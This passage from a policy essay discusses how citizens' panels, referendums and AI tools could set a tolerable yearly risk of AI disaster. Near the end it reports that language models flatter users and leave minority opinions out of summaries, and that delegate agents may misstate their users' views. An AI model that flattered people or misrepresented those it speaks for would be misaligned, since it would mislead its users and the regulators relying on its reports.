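Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops, called "GM Nation?", was instead open to anyone. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and 54% of those who answered said they never wanted such crops grown in Britain. Since campaigners had a strong reason to turn up, the organisers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue and brought them together twice. A separate survey by academic evaluators found the wider public much more undecided than the people at the meetings.

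As members of the recruited group learned more, they saw more possible benefits, especially in medicine. They also grew more worried about the risks, and in that respect moved closer to the activists.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and said it would judge each crop separately. It approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, but the manufacturer soon gave up on growing it in Britain. Ministers responded to the debate, as they had promised, but did not adopt the participants' main request. A government could treat a public debate on AI thresholds the same way, and might be right to if the participants were as unrepresentative. It would be fairer to tell people beforehand how much their views will count.

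#### Panels on AI

In November 2025, the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, brought together 40 people for an assembly on AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains their 20 proposals and a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers call the report a "compass" for policymakers (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*), which leaves politicians free not to follow it.

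A year later, about 150 people drawn by lot from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after a three-month process that covered AI, among other subjects. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will use the recommendations to "inform" its work. It is too early to say what they will change. Neither panel's published summary mentions what chance of catastrophe would be tolerable.

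An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It recommended one again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain.

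*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a panel with more leverage. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by laboratories, researchers and public petitions. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. These constitutions would govern how models behave, but a government could also make contracts conditional on meeting a risk limit. This would be weaker than a law, because a developer could refuse the contracts and ignore the council.

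### Referendums

In a referendum, the legislature or a petition puts a question on the ballot, both sides campaign, and every voter can take part. The result can bind the government even when it is inconvenient for the government. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when 50.5% of voters rejected it in 1978, and the plant never opened. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, and the Swiss parliament has extended it several times.

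Zwentendorf suggests that a public vote can stop even a finished project, and a model that a company has already paid to train is a similar case. But a ballot usually offers only yes or no, and most voters have little time to study the subject. A referendum could therefore settle whether to ban superintelligent AI more easily than whether to set the acceptable risk at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

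Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum to change its abortion law. In 2017 the assembly of 99 citizens recommended a much more liberal law. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and 66.4% of voters agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. Legislators then set the limit for abortion without specific grounds at 12 weeks. This process let a small group of citizens study the question, while the vote gave the decision authority.

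### From a panel's answers to a number

Suppose a government asks the 100 members of a panel for the highest yearly chance of an AI disaster they would tolerate. After hearing the evidence, 40 say 1 in 1,000,000, 30 say 1 in 100,000 and 30 say 1 in 1,000. The panel's overall figure depends on how the organisers combine the members' answers.

| Rule | Highest yearly chance allowed |
|---|---|
| Take the average | About 1 in 3,300 |
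| Take the median, the answer in the middle | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three quarters of members must accept the risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The same 100 answers produce limits that differ about 300-fold. The average is so loose because 1 in 1,000 is a thousand times larger than 1 in 1,000,000, so the 30 most tolerant members account for almost 99% of the total. A member can also raise the average by exaggerating: if one of those 30 said 1 in 10 instead, the average would more than quadruple, while the median would not change.

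Only 60 members would accept 1 in 100,000, too few under the three-quarters rule, so the limit falls to the figure that everyone accepts. This protects people who fear a disaster most, but gives up any benefits that the other 60 would have accepted more risk to get. If the law instead allowed AI by default and required three quarters of the panel to agree to any restriction, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would also fail, because only 70 members want one that strict or stricter. The limit would then be 1 in 1,000. A supermajority rule can thus give the strictest answer or the loosest one, depending on the default when too few members agree.

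A larger panel is also more likely to have the same median as the whole population. If the population were split 40, 30 and 30 in the same way, fewer than 3% of random panels of 100 would have a different median from the population's. With 15 members, as in a Danish conference, about a quarter would.

Even a well-drawn panel can lose members before it meets. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. If 20 of the strictest members of the invented panel dropped out and nobody replaced them, three quarters of the remaining 80 would accept 1 in 100,000, and the limit would become ten times looser. Organisers usually keep substitutes ready, and Assos and colleagues developed a method that uses past dropout rates to choose them. It kept panels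 more representative than the usual approach did, with fewer substitutes.

Once the panel has a figure, a legislature could adopt it as law or a regulator could use it as guidance. Analysts would then convert it into a capability threshold. Whoever convenes the panel should choose the rule for combining members' answers before anyone answers. Otherwise, an official who has seen the answers could pick the rule that produces the limit they prefer.

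### Whether citizens can do the job

A panel of ordinary people would lack the technical knowledge to work out whether a model had helped an attacker make a virus. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, accepts this and proposes leaving the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, partly because sharing the details could be dangerous. It proposes that assemblies judge how much risk society should bear for which goals, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies would still depend on experts to explain what benefits society would lose under a stricter limit.

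There is good evidence that people learn during deliberation. In the research that Enríquez and colleagues review, participants gain factual knowledge, change their views in response to evidence and often become more moderate. The recruited group in "GM Nation?", however, became more worried as it learned. People are also more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. The review appears in a paper arguing for more deliberation, so a critic might have chosen different studies. Better decisions are also harder to demonstrate than greater knowledge, because nobody has a correct answer to compare with the participants' answer.

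**Small probabilities.** Many people treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 alike, as "very unlikely". In surveys about safety measures, people often say they would pay almost as much for a small reduction in risk as for a much larger one. In a 2001 study by Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham, pictures such as arrays of dots made people's answers much more sensitive to the size of the risk. A panel could use similar pictures and compare AI with familiar dangers. It could also express the risk as one expected disaster in 100,000 years, though that might wrongly suggest the disaster is 100,000 years away.

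If members still couldn't tell the figures apart, their answers would be close to meaningless. In that case, the organisers would do better to ask which trade-offs members accept, as Fischhoff proposes, and let analysts work out the number.

**Organisers and lobbyists.** Whoever runs a panel chooses the question, the experts and the background reading. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, would probably vet them, so companies would help to teach the people who judge them. Excluding industry would deprive the panel of the people who know the models best. It might be fairer to let opponents choose some of the experts, and to publish everything the members see. Lobbyists find a panel harder to influence than a legislature because its members are unknown until they are drawn and serve only briefly.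 But they can later lobby the politicians who receive the panel's report.

Citizens' panels are slow. The European panel took three months, and a permanent one might still need weeks for each question. AI companies can release several models in that time, so a panel couldn't approve every release, but it could decide how much risk is tolerable. The forum post on assemblies suggests that a panel could also set the limits of emergency action in advance. If citizens had agreed before June 2026 on what justified shutting down a model, officials could still have acted against Fable 5 within days, and outsiders could have judged their actions against that standard.

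Cost also limits the size of citizens' assemblies, because organizers have to pay members, cover their travel and hire trained facilitators. Most assemblies have 50 to 200 members, so everyone else still has to trust people they did not choose.

### AI as an assistant and as a stand-in

AI could make deliberation cheaper by translating, summarising comments and moderating discussions. The OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, studied 50 such uses in 22 countries. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), a press release, reports that an AI tool halved the time taken to analyse written responses to a consultation in Cambridge, England. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation run on Polis, the platform Anthropic used for its public constitution.

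Enríquez and colleagues support this kind of help as long as people still do the reasoning and make the decision. They warn that language models lean towards Western values, flatter their users and tend to leave minority opinions out of summaries. Leaving out minority opinions could change the threshold. For example, a summary of the invented panel that described a "broad consensus" around 1 in 100,000 would omit the 40 members who wanted a limit ten times stricter.

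In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions with each other, followed by national citizens' assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it face some consequences.

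She acknowledges weaknesses in the first stage. Chatbot users aren't representative of humanity, and she cites an *Economist* investigation that found 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in international surveys. The companies would also control the models that turned people's answers into a text, which would be awkward in any consultation but especially in one about limits on those companies.

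#### Agents that speak for citizens

An AI agent could also take part in a discussion on a person's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested this with 746 Americans. Each person helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by sending an agent to represent them in one, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

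Participants preferred an agent to a single AI, and preferred speaking for themselves to either. But none of them deliberated with other people, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a citizens' panel. When asked to imagine that comparison, they split evenly. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, since a person can be pleased with an agent that argued badly.

The team had earlier run nearly 6,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. Agents moved the result closer to their person's wishes when told to write longer messages or cooperate less, and when they stated preferences as numbers. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on a model from the French company Mistral had less. A citizen with a better model or a more aggressive prompt could therefore have more influence than a neighbour,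 which equal voting is meant to prevent. Organisers could give everyone the same model and limit message length, but Anthis and colleagues have yet to test how well limits on speaking would work.

They suggest that agents could discuss private information that a company or government cannot show the public. That would be useful for thresholds, because the American government's test for dangerous hacking ability is classified. But citizens couldn't check whether an agent drew the right conclusion from evidence they can't see.

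A public website called Habermolt has tried the idea outside the laboratory. Its AI agents interview their users, remember their views and then join discussions while the users are away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *HABERMOLT: Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that opinions the agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the specific topic, although only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". The opinions may have reflected the habits of language models more than the views of the users.

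Users can correct what their agents say, and the site emails them an example to check each week. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but Low and colleagues cannot tell how many never looked. If an agent told a regulator that its user would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the user might never find out.
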